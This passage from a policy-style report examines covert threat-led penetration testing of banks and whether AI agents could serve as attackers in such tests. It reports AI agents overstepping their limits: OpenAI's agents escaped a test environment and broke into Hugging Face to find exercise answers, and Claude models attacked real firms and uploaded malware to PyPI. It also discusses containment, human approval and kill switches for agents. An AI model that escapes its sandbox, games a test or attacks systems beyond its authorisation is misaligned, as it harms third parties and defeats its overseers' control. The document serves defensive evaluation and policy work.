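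It is also unclear whether a test overstates or understates the danger from real criminals. Testers work under limits that criminals ignore, but they can get help from the bank and don't risk prison if caught. SILENTSHIELD's testers reported the flaw they had used to get in, which gave the agency a warning that a criminal would not have given.

Finally, the results go out of date. A bank may fix every weakness the test found and then buy a company with an insecure network six months later. Its last attestation would still be accurate about the test, but the bank might have become easier to attack.

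### Whether learning is enough

Supporters of these tests have a good reply to much of this, that the aim is learning. Veldhaven doesn't need a control group to justify deleting an exposed password file or making an analyst's alerts clearer. Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* also describes the purpose as learning, and says the replay and purple teaming anchor the lessons in the firm. A leg-up may make the test a worse measure of the bank's overall security but still help the bank find a fault deep in its network.

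Stricter measurement could also make the tests worse. If supervisors ranked banks by captured flags, control teams would have a reason to choose easy targets and withhold leg-ups, as people worried about the Dutch programme foresaw. Banks can no longer opt out now that the tests are compulsory, but they can still try to make them less ambitious.

The reply doesn't cover every use of the results, however. The Bank of England's 2025 review says CBEST "continues to deliver strong assurance" and calls it highly effective, but a list of weaknesses cannot establish how well the programme works. Whether firms learn from the tests also needs evidence. The Bank advises firms to check that repairs reduce their exposure, and a second test of the same route would check this directly. Publishing how often such retests succeed would reveal more about learning than another list of common faults.

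The Bank also strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments. New testers may find what the old ones missed, but the change makes a firm's successive results harder to compare, because a better result might mean stronger defences or weaker testers. For a programme that aims at learning, the benefit probably outweighs this drawback.

### The case for continuous automated testing

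Some critics prefer continuous testing with software. In breach and attack simulation, a program regularly carries out known attack steps and checks whether the firm's defences block them or raise an alert. If a software update disabled one of Veldhaven's detection rules two months after its covert test, a program that repeated the matching attack every week would expose the fault within days. The next compulsory test might be almost three years away.

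Automation also solves some of the measurement problems, because the program records failures as well as successes and can repeat exactly the same step before and after a repair. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024) describes how the security company AttackIQ turned the techniques from SILENTSHIELD into automated tests that its customers can run. AttackIQ sells such tests, so it is not a neutral judge of their value, but the basic argument about frequency doesn't depend on the vendor.

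SILENTSHIELD shows what an automated test could miss. The agency's software caught the program in the forged email, so an automated test of that step might have recorded a success. Afterwards, though, people didn't read the alerts or tell each other what they had found. An automated test could follow an alert through to an analyst's decision, but analysts who saw the same simulated attack every week would soon learn to recognise it.

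Repeating known methods can also create false confidence. The federal agency's defenders had become good at catching their own internal testers but missed a team that worked differently. A program that replays last year's attacks could have the same effect. Human testers, by contrast, can change course when they find an old password file. Commercial AI agents that choose their own route may narrow the gap between such programs and human testers.

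The two methods are better at different jobs, so a firm has little reason to choose only one. After the replay, Veldhaven could turn each technical step its defenders missed into a weekly automated check, and ask its next testers to avoid those steps and look for new routes. A firm could also have people run covert tests more often, like the year-round attacks that US Pacific Command approved. That would keep the human element, but the ECB estimates that a single test takes each control team member hundreds of hours, so few banks could keep it up.

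## What AI attackers have done on live networks

AI agents can now carry out long intrusions with little human direction, but most of the published evidence comes from networks that had no defenders or whose defenders had agreed to let the agent through. In the few cases where an AI attacked defenders without warning, the attack was not an arranged test, and most of these attacks were accidents.

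How much a case reveals about defence depends on whether anyone was protecting the network and whether they knew what was coming.

| Case | Who defended the network | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's simulated networks | Nobody | – | – |
| ARTEMIS at a university | IT staff | They knew of the test | Watched, and allowed actions they would normally have blocked |
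| OpenClaw at Sophos | The company's own monitoring | Sophos ran the test itself | Raised many alerts |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security staff | Nothing | Detected the agents and removed them |
| Anthropic's Claude models at outside organisations | Each organisation's own staff | Nothing | At least two noticed nothing; one removed a malicious program after an hour |
| Cathedral's agents at Anthropic | Anthropic's security staff | Outsiders may look for flaws at any time | Detected some of the activity and cut off access |

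### Simulated networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Neither has active defenders.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model by spending more on computing power.

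In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete both ranges. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With only ten attempts, its true success rate on "The Last Ones" could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Anthropic has since built newer versions of Mythos, so AI attackers can probably do better on such ranges now.

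The agents begin with access to the network, which would count as a leg-up in a covert test. The lack of defenders probably matters more. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing the agent and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, it would get through them all unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, the success rate would be about 43%. Results from the ranges don't establish which assumption is more realistic, or whether an agent that lost one route would find another.

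### Authorised tests at a university and a security company

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents were six existing ones and the researchers' own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents and another component checks their findings.

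ARTEMIS ran in two versions, built on different models. The better version came second overall with 11 findings, nine of them valid, and the other came seventh. Three of the existing agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early. The other three ranked below at least eight of the ten professionals.

The ranking combined points for the severity of each flaw and for the technical skill needed to find and exploit it, but gave none for staying hidden. The better version of ARTEMIS came second on severity and third on skill, so its high position doesn't depend on how the researchers weighted the two.

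The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour they quote for ARTEMIS is for a version that came seventh. Both ARTEMIS figures are for 2025 models, and the study had too few participants to test whether the differences in performance were more than chance.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals did. For example, it claimed to have logged in to systems that had rejected its password. In a test like Veldhaven's, the bank's records would expose such a mistake, but a control team would have to check every claimed flag. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its login page.

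The university's IT team knew about the test, and staff manually approved flagged actions that the security controls would normally have blocked. A researcher watched each agent continuously and could stop it at any time. These precautions were sensible on a network people depended on, but they mean the study measured how well agents find flaws, not whether they can get past defenders who are trying to stop them.

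Each approval helped the attacker at exactly the point where the defences had noticed something. The approvals also helped the professionals, but perhaps less than they helped ARTEMIS, which had up to eight sub-agents working at once and may have set off more alarms than a person working alone.

In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found*, McKerchar describes how testers at Sophos, a security company, gave the AI agent OpenClaw a standard set of attack tools and access to one of the company's older production networks. They chose this network partly because most critical systems were elsewhere, and partly because they had not tested it for a while and wanted the agent to find something.

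According to McKerchar, OpenClaw produced 23 useful findings, stayed within its limits and cut one stage of the work from three days to three hours. Sophos sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. The agent also had a lot of help from the testers, who wrote its instructions from their own established procedures and had to approve some of its actions, such as renting a powerful computer to crack a password.

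McKerchar calls Sophos's attack a "deliberately noisy penetration test" and welcomes the many alerts it set off. The alerts show that Sophos's sensors could detect a noisy agent, but not that an analyst who did not know about the test would have acted on them. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD test, the defenders did not always read such alerts.

McKerchar thinks a stealthy attack would have needed a different design and that the underlying models would probably have refused more often. They regularly refused to help even with the noisy attack. Other companies, such as XBOW, sell agents that test systems autonomously. A firm that wants to use such a product in a covert test should ask the seller how often defenders who didn't know about the agent noticed it, because the number of flaws an agent finds doesn't show how well it avoids detection.

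### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and looked for the answers to the exercises, which Hugging Face seemed likely to host. OpenAI had not intended to test Hugging Face, which had not agreed to a test.

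Both companies have published accounts. OpenAI reports in its technical review that its own staff saw warning signs well before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test; they let it continue | |
| 5 July | Another alert; staff find that agents control an internal server and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
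| 11–13 July | | Agents break in and spread; staff detect and remove them |
| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion, attacker unknown |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | A third alert, about activity on OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contact the company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the passwords |
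| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, and it flagged the intrusion after connecting several signals. But the alert did not page anyone, according to *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security vendor Anzenna. The agents spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI says they went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several groups in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

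Hugging Face's staff closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords. They also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a covert test, the control team would have stopped the staff from contacting law enforcement.

The defenders also used AI to investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines. An announced exercise with harmless sample data might not have revealed this problem.

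According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the exercises. Schneier also asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act punishes intentional access, and OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended.

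A human team would struggle to match the number of AI attackers. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly. METR counted about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. EU rules require an external testing team of at least three people. An agent is not equivalent to a person, but defenders who have practised only against small human teams may be unprepared for so much activity at once.

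On 27 June, OpenAI staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to an approved test, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. Unlike the Democratic National Committee, which had mistaken a test for an attack, OpenAI recognised its test but did not act on the fact that the test had exceeded its limits. Control teams therefore need to check both that an alert matches the testers' log and that the testers were allowed to do what the log records. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

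### Claude models on other companies' systems

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

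- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to go further into the company's network.
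- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

PyPI's automated security systems removed the program after about an hour, but by then it had run on the 15 systems. Other defenders did much worse. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either until it went looking, although the earliest dated from April.

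In a later assessment, Anthropic says that the models never tried to hide what they had done, and that they used only basic techniques in the three incidents it announced in July. This is good evidence that unwarned defenders can miss a simple attack that nobody tries to conceal, but weaker evidence about well-defended firms. An organisation that leaves itself open to basic techniques probably has poor monitoring too. The research model also found its victim only after scanning thousands of other targets, whereas a bank's testers can't switch to an easier bank when they get stuck.

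### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to US companies and government, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the *Washington Post*'s account, which draws on a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to reach meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages, through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from another company.

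The attack was deliberate. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws and follow its rules. Anthropic's defenders therefore knew that someone might attack at any time, much like bank analysts who know that covert tests happen but not when.

Anthropic's monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to a statement quoted in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). "The same day" could mean the day the agents got in or the day someone noticed them. The defence would look much weaker if the agents had been inside for a week rather than an afternoon. Because the monitoring detected only part of the activity, it is also unclear whether the defenders saw the agents reach the most sensitive files.

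The 12-hour figure leaves out several days that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had already spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If they spent three days on this, the whole attempt took about seven times as long as the headline figure. The failed attempts also count in Anthropic's favour, just as Veldhaven's laptop software earned credit for stopping the testers' forged emails.

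The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the findings' importance for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it did inside the systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news article. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

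Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in this dispute, because Cathedral has products to sell and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. A control team would have known when the agents started, what they were allowed to access and when the defenders first reacted, so most of these points would not be in dispute.

### How close these intrusions come to a covert test

The intrusions at Hugging Face, Anthropic and the Claude models' victims are closer to a covert test of AI attackers than any simulated network or authorised trial described here. The systems were real, the defenders had their usual workload, and nobody had told them to expect an AI agent.

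But nobody ran these attacks as tests, so the results are hard to interpret. Hugging Face's staff rightly removed the agents as soon as they could after detecting them, and there was no control team to let the agents continue. We therefore don't know what the agents would have done with another week. Nobody at OpenAI was following the intrusion as it happened, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

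Without agreed flags, it is also unclear what counts as success. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face, which would probably count as a serious defeat for the defenders in a bank test. But the agents were looking for the answers to a set of exercises. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or steal customer records would have needed different steps, which the defenders might have noticed earlier or later than they noticed the agents. Cathedral could stop wherever its findings looked impressive. A success rate across these cases would combine outcomes that have little in common.

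The companies involved also decide much of what the public learns. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the response after 19 July, which matter most for judging OpenAI's defenders. The public knows about these mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them.

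Three researchers carried out the review over six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents, with an initial eight weeks and access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

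Even a company that wants to be open can get its first account wrong. Anthropic's original search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The four incidents do not include a separate one that AISI reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

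These cases cannot show how often defenders catch AI attackers. Intrusions that neither side notices never become public, which makes defenders look better than they are. Attempts that a firewall blocks in the first minute rarely get their own report, which makes defenders look worse. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a success rate either, because most of those transcripts did not record an attack.

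In one respect, these accidents provide better evidence than most criminal attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic recorded their models' actions and written reasoning, whereas investigators of a crime usually have only the traces left on the victim's machines. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, in what resembled the start of a replay, and found the same stolen passwords and the same outside account in both investigations. The organisations that had noticed nothing could do the same with Anthropic's records, searching their old logs for each step to find out whether it had left no trace, raised no alert, or raised an alert that someone ignored.

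## Whether a covert test could host an AI attacker evaluation

A covert test already has agreed flags, a complete log, and a control team that can let the attack continue after the defenders notice it, all of which the accidental AI intrusions lacked. A bank could replace the testers with an AI agent to find out how it performs against real defenders who don't know about the test. But the current rules are written for attacks carried out by qualified people, and most of the safeguards that would make an agent acceptable would also change what the test measures.

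### Three uses of AI in a test

| Use of AI | What it can show | Under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers imitate criminals who use AI | How the bank copes with such criminals' methods | Allowed |
| Human testers use AI tools | How the bank copes with skilled testers | Allowed, with the usual approvals |
| An AI agent attacks largely alone | How capable the agent is against real defenders | Not provided for |

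Testers need no new rule to imitate criminals who use AI, because scenarios can draw on intelligence about real attacks. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a November warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about incidents in which AI agents attacked organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. The agents used common tools on familiar weaknesses, but they were fast, persistent and cheap to run. If a bank wants to go beyond such intelligence, the European Commission lets it base one scenario on a possible future threat.

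Fabian (2026), Google's head of red teams, expects extortion gangs to adopt AI agents more readily than attackers who pursue specific targets. In Fabian's view, given in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, the second group would be reluctant to risk hard-won access on something unpredictable. The extortion scenario would therefore be the natural one to adapt at Veldhaven. Human testers can only partly imitate an agent's speed. They can write a script that runs a series of steps in seconds, but a script can't look for another route when a step fails.

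Testers already use AI tools widely. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the professional body CREST of 26 providers of threat-led tests. In the survey, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance. Of those that used it to imitate attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic, although they were judging their own work. The delegated regulation doesn't mention AI, so the same people remain responsible for the attack whatever tools they use.

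An agent can't replace those people, because the Commission's requirements for team size and experience apply to human testers. A team could argue that an autonomous agent is one of its tools. No article forbids using one this way, but the control team and the authority would have to approve it in the test plan. None of the 11 regulated testing providers that answered CREST's question about autonomy lets AI test on its own.

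### What the authorities plan

No authority appears to have published rules for letting an AI agent attack a bank's live systems autonomously. The UK has come closest to changing its covert tests. The trade association UK Finance (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, a scheme introduced in 2024 that brings threat-led testing to a wider range of firms. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in several forms of testing, but did not name either scheme. Neither source mentions an autonomous attacker, and testers could run an AI scenario by hand.

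In the same letter, Bailey argued that success on simulated networks did not show that AI models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. He added that the best models still seemed to struggle to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding conditions. Days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This weakens his point about reliability but not about covertness, because the defenders detected them. A covert test could provide evidence on both reliability and covertness.

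The Bank of England has firmer plans for its stress tests. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. In the 2024 test, firms modelled the effects of hypothetical disruptions and discussed their responses in workshops, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. If the 2027 test has the same format, it will not involve an attack on a live system.

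Other UK publications urge firms to strengthen their defences. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that AI models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities, at greater speed and lower cost, but the statement added no new expectations. The practices that regulators published in November are not binding either, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

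*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) surveys financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions and finds that most are reinforcing existing rules rather than writing new ones for AI. The ECB has asked banks to use AI tools to look for weaknesses and to update their plans for severe disruptions, but it doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI agents in TIBER-EU tests. Hong Kong's monetary authority is working with the industry on a new testing framework aimed at response and recovery.

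According to Bailey, the G7's group of cyber experts, which the Bank of England co-chairs with the US Treasury, planned in July to expand its work on AI. The group appears to have made no public statement in late 2026 on AI in covert tests. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Mythos moment?* that regulators develop scenarios with AI-enabled attacks, and that operators of important financial infrastructure take part in testing new models before release.

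CREST is likely to set practical standards before the regulators do. In September it accredited the first ten providers of AI-enabled penetration testing (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The accreditation is optional and covers ordinary penetration tests. CREST says the accreditation is meant to assure clients that testers use AI in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way, and lists additional requirements for threat-led tests as "coming soon".

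### What carries over

Flags work for an agent much as they do for people, as long as the bank's own records confirm each one, since ARTEMIS, the agent in the university trial, reported logins as successful when they had failed. Flags would also need more careful wording. A human tester told to "demonstrate the theft of funds" would probably ask what that allowed, while an agent might move real money. An agent might also take a shortcut, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for the answers to their exercises. Veldhaven should therefore keep the control team's papers, which describe the flags and the dummy payment, off any network the agent could reach.

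The log could be better than a human team's, because software can record every command as the agent issues it. It can often record the model's written reasoning too, which is useful in the replay but may not fully explain the agent's choices. Evaluators could also restart the agent from a saved point on a copy of the system to see what it would have done if an analyst had disconnected the laptop an hour earlier, whereas human testers can only guess what they would have done.

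The control team would still follow the defenders' response and keep the test secret, but the rules on leg-ups would serve two conflicting purposes. The Commission wants leg-ups to arrive in time for the bank to learn about its inner defences, while an evaluator wants to know how far the agent gets without help. To serve both, the evaluator could record the agent's unaided result at the first leg-up, and the test could then continue for the bank's benefit.

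### What does not fit

Tester qualifications are meant to show that the attackers know how to avoid damage. An AI agent has no professional history, so the nearest equivalent would be the track record of that exact model version with the same instructions and tools, and a new version would need a new record.

Weekly meetings are far too slow for overseeing an AI attacker. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days in the Hugging Face intrusion. At that pace, people meeting weekly would have to review almost 25,000 actions that were already complete, and even those meeting daily would have to review about 3,500.

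The greatest gap is judgement, because the present controls rely on a tester to recognise a risky step and call the payments expert before taking it. An AI agent may not recognise the risk, and it could take the next step before the expert responds.

Crisanto and colleagues list safeguards for financial firms' own use of autonomous AI, including limits on its access to tools and data, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop it. An attacking agent would need similar safeguards. The four below are proposals, not requirements of CBEST, TIBER-EU or DORA.

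#### Limits enforced by the network

The bank could send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks every address outside the agreed list, so that the agent couldn't attack another company if it misread its instructions. But once the agent controls a bank laptop, its commands to other machines may bypass the gateway, so the bank would need internal barriers too. Someone independent should check these controls before the attack, because in the Claude incidents a configuration error left open a connection that was supposed to be closed.

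These barriers would make the agent look less dangerous than it is if they block routes a real attacker could use, such as one through a supplier. New internal barriers might also stop attacks that the bank's normal network would let through, and installing them might alert network staff to the test. The evaluators should report each blocked attempt, because it shows both a route the agent tried to take and a failure to stay within its limits.

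#### Human approval

The agent could work freely on routine steps but wait for a person's approval before changing data, using an administrator account or entering a critical system. The software that gives the agent its tools should enforce the wait, so that it doesn't depend on the agent asking. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* covers the design of such software for cyber defence.

Waiting for approvals gives the defenders extra time. If an agent could get from the first alert to the payments flag in one hour, but has to wait 20 minutes for each of six approvals, the attack takes three hours. An analyst who responds after 90 minutes would stop it in the test but would be too late in a real attack. Pogorelec reports that CREST's study recognises this problem and recommends recording such changes in the test's conditions.

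Evaluators could subtract the pauses and report that the agent would have reached the flag first. This is only an estimate, because a faster attack would also bring the alerts closer together, which might make an analyst more suspicious. The approvals also affect the agent. It learns from a refusal that a route is closed, and a careful approver may prevent mistakes that would have exposed it.

#### An automatic stop

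A person may react too slowly, so software could stop the agent when payments slow down, an unexpected record changes or the control team's connection fails. The software must block the agent's network access and end every program it has started, not just ask the agent to stop. It can't undo a command that has already crashed a server.

A stopped attack doesn't show whether the defenders would have detected it. Suppose an agent makes 20 attacks at several banks, the stop ends five of them, and the defenders detect six of the other 15. The detection rate among completed attacks is 40%. If the defenders would have caught all five stopped attacks, the rate for all 20 would be 55%. If they would have caught none, it would be 30%. Leaving out the stopped attacks probably makes the agent look stealthier than it is, because an attack that disrupts payments is likely to attract attention. Evaluators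 should publish the whole range, from 30% to 55%.

#### Rehearsal on a copy

The bank could first run the agent on a copy of its payment system filled with dummy data. This might reveal that the agent tends to use a command that freezes the software. However, an agent can behave differently each time, so a few safe rehearsals prove little. After 20 rehearsals without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 accident-free rehearsals.

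Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000–10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and $50–100 with the cheapest models. At those prices, 299 full rehearsals would cost $1.5–3 million with Mythos Preview or $15,000–30,000 with the cheapest models. A copy of the live system also lacks the bank's ordinary traffic and some of its connections, so the live system could still fail in ways that no rehearsal revealed.

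Rehearsals on a copy of the network can make the agent look more capable than it is. If it remembers the copy, it enters the live network with inside knowledge, much like testers in a grey-box test. Erasing its memory solves only part of the problem, because the people who write its instructions will remember what worked. To prevent this, one team could run the safety rehearsals while another, which never sees the results, prepares the agent for the attack.

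### Bank data and the model provider

An agent that runs on a provider's servers sends the provider much of what it finds, which could include passwords, network maps and customer records. In CREST's survey, 92% of respondents thought that sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval. Only 62% thought the same about autonomous testing, which suggests that respondents worry more about data than about control. The bank's contract would have to specify where the provider stores the data and for how long, who can read it, and whether the provider may train models on it.

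Two technical measures could reduce the exposure:

- The testers could replace each stolen password with a label before the model sees it. The model could then ask to log in with "password 7" without knowing what it was. But it couldn't notice that an employee had changed "Summer2025" to "Summer2026", so it would miss a route open to a real attacker.
- The bank could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. The data would stay inside the bank, but AISI estimated in July that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

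An open-weight model may be a good choice for testing a bank against today's criminals, since the NCSC has warned of attackers who use cheap open models or buy illegal access to commercial ones. It would be the wrong choice for finding out what the most capable AI can do.

The public versions of commercial models often refuse to attack, so a failed test might reflect a refusal rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic give selected organisations versions with fewer restrictions, but a result with one of these wouldn't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could do. The provider might also mistake the test for a crime and close the account, so someone there may have to be told about it.

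Access can disappear for political reasons too. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. Access returned on 1 July. A European bank that had started an attack with Fable 5 on its release day would have lost its attacker for almost three weeks. The control team should decide beforehand whether such an interruption pauses the test or ends it.

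### Liability and ethics review

If an agent crashed Veldhaven's payment server, the bank, the testing company and the model provider could each blame the others. The testers' insurance must cover misconduct and negligence, but an insurer might argue that a command no person chose was neither. The policy should therefore mention autonomous actions.

The contracts could divide losses according to which safeguard failed. The bank would pay if it listed another company's address by mistake, the testing company if it set up the gateway wrongly, and the model provider if it changed the model during the test without notice. This is a proposal, and a provider might refuse any such liability.

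An evaluation of an AI attacker more clearly needs an ethics review than an ordinary covert test does. Evaluators who compare detection rates across banks and publish them are trying to produce general knowledge, and their results depend on how particular analysts behave. The analysts at Veldhaven may have accepted covert tests as part of their job, but not experiments that help a technology company understand its product.

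The review should also decide whether the agent may contact staff. AI can clone a manager's voice or hold a long, friendly correspondence with an employee, and CREST's study recommends specific justification and authorisation for such methods. Veldhaven's testers must end a call if the person becomes distressed, but an agent may not notice the distress. The simplest safeguard is to ban contact with staff and give the agent an account instead. The evaluation would then not measure how well AI deceives people, a skill that may be one of its main advantages as an attacker.

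### Who may publish a dangerous result

If an agent reached Veldhaven's payments flag in three hours without anyone noticing, the model's developer might want to publish the result because it is impressive, or suppress it because it is alarming. The bank would want secrecy. A public warning would help other banks, but criminals would also learn from it which model to use.

The Commission bans testers from disclosing results without authorisation, but the delegated regulation doesn't specify who can give it. The parties should settle this before the attack, when nobody knows whom the result will embarrass. A workable agreement, which no authority has yet proposed, could have these terms:

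1. The bank keeps the full log, and the authority can read it.
2. The developer promptly receives the parts that concern its model, without anything that identifies the bank or its weaknesses.
3. If the agent finds a flaw in software that other firms use, the supplier hears about it first.
4. The authority publishes the method and outcome by an agreed date, even if the result is unwelcome, but leaves out working instructions for the attack.

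Putting the authority in charge would give the developer less influence than OpenAI had over METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion. But the authority has interests too, and might delay publishing a result that made its own supervision look weak. A fixed publication date would make that harder. The authority could postpone the date once if a dangerous flaw had not been fixed, and would have to announce the delay.

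If only one bank has hosted an AI attacker, withholding its name may not protect its identity, because staff, suppliers or competitors might guess which bank it was. Waiting to report results until several banks have finished would protect them better and make the results more meaningful.

### How many tests an answer needs

One undetected attack would prove that an agent can get past a bank's defenders, but not how often it would. If an agent carries out three independent scenarios and the defenders detect none, the true detection rate could still be as high as 63%. That is the rate at which three misses in a row would have a 5% chance:

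(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 0.63

Comparing attackers takes much more data. Suppose defenders detect 80% of attacks by human testers and 50% of attacks by an AI agent. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With p₁ and p₂ as the two detection rates and p̄ as their average, the standard formula for the number of scenarios in each group is:

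n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50% and 80%, n is 39 scenarios per group. If each bank hosts three independent scenarios, the comparison needs 13 banks with AI attackers and 13 with human attackers.

Scenarios at the same bank are not independent, because the same analysts and sensors face all of them. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, the required number of scenarios rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6. Each group then needs about 62 scenarios, or 21 banks at three scenarios each. The two groups together would need 42 banks, more than half of the roughly 80 banking groups that an official said had to undergo a test.

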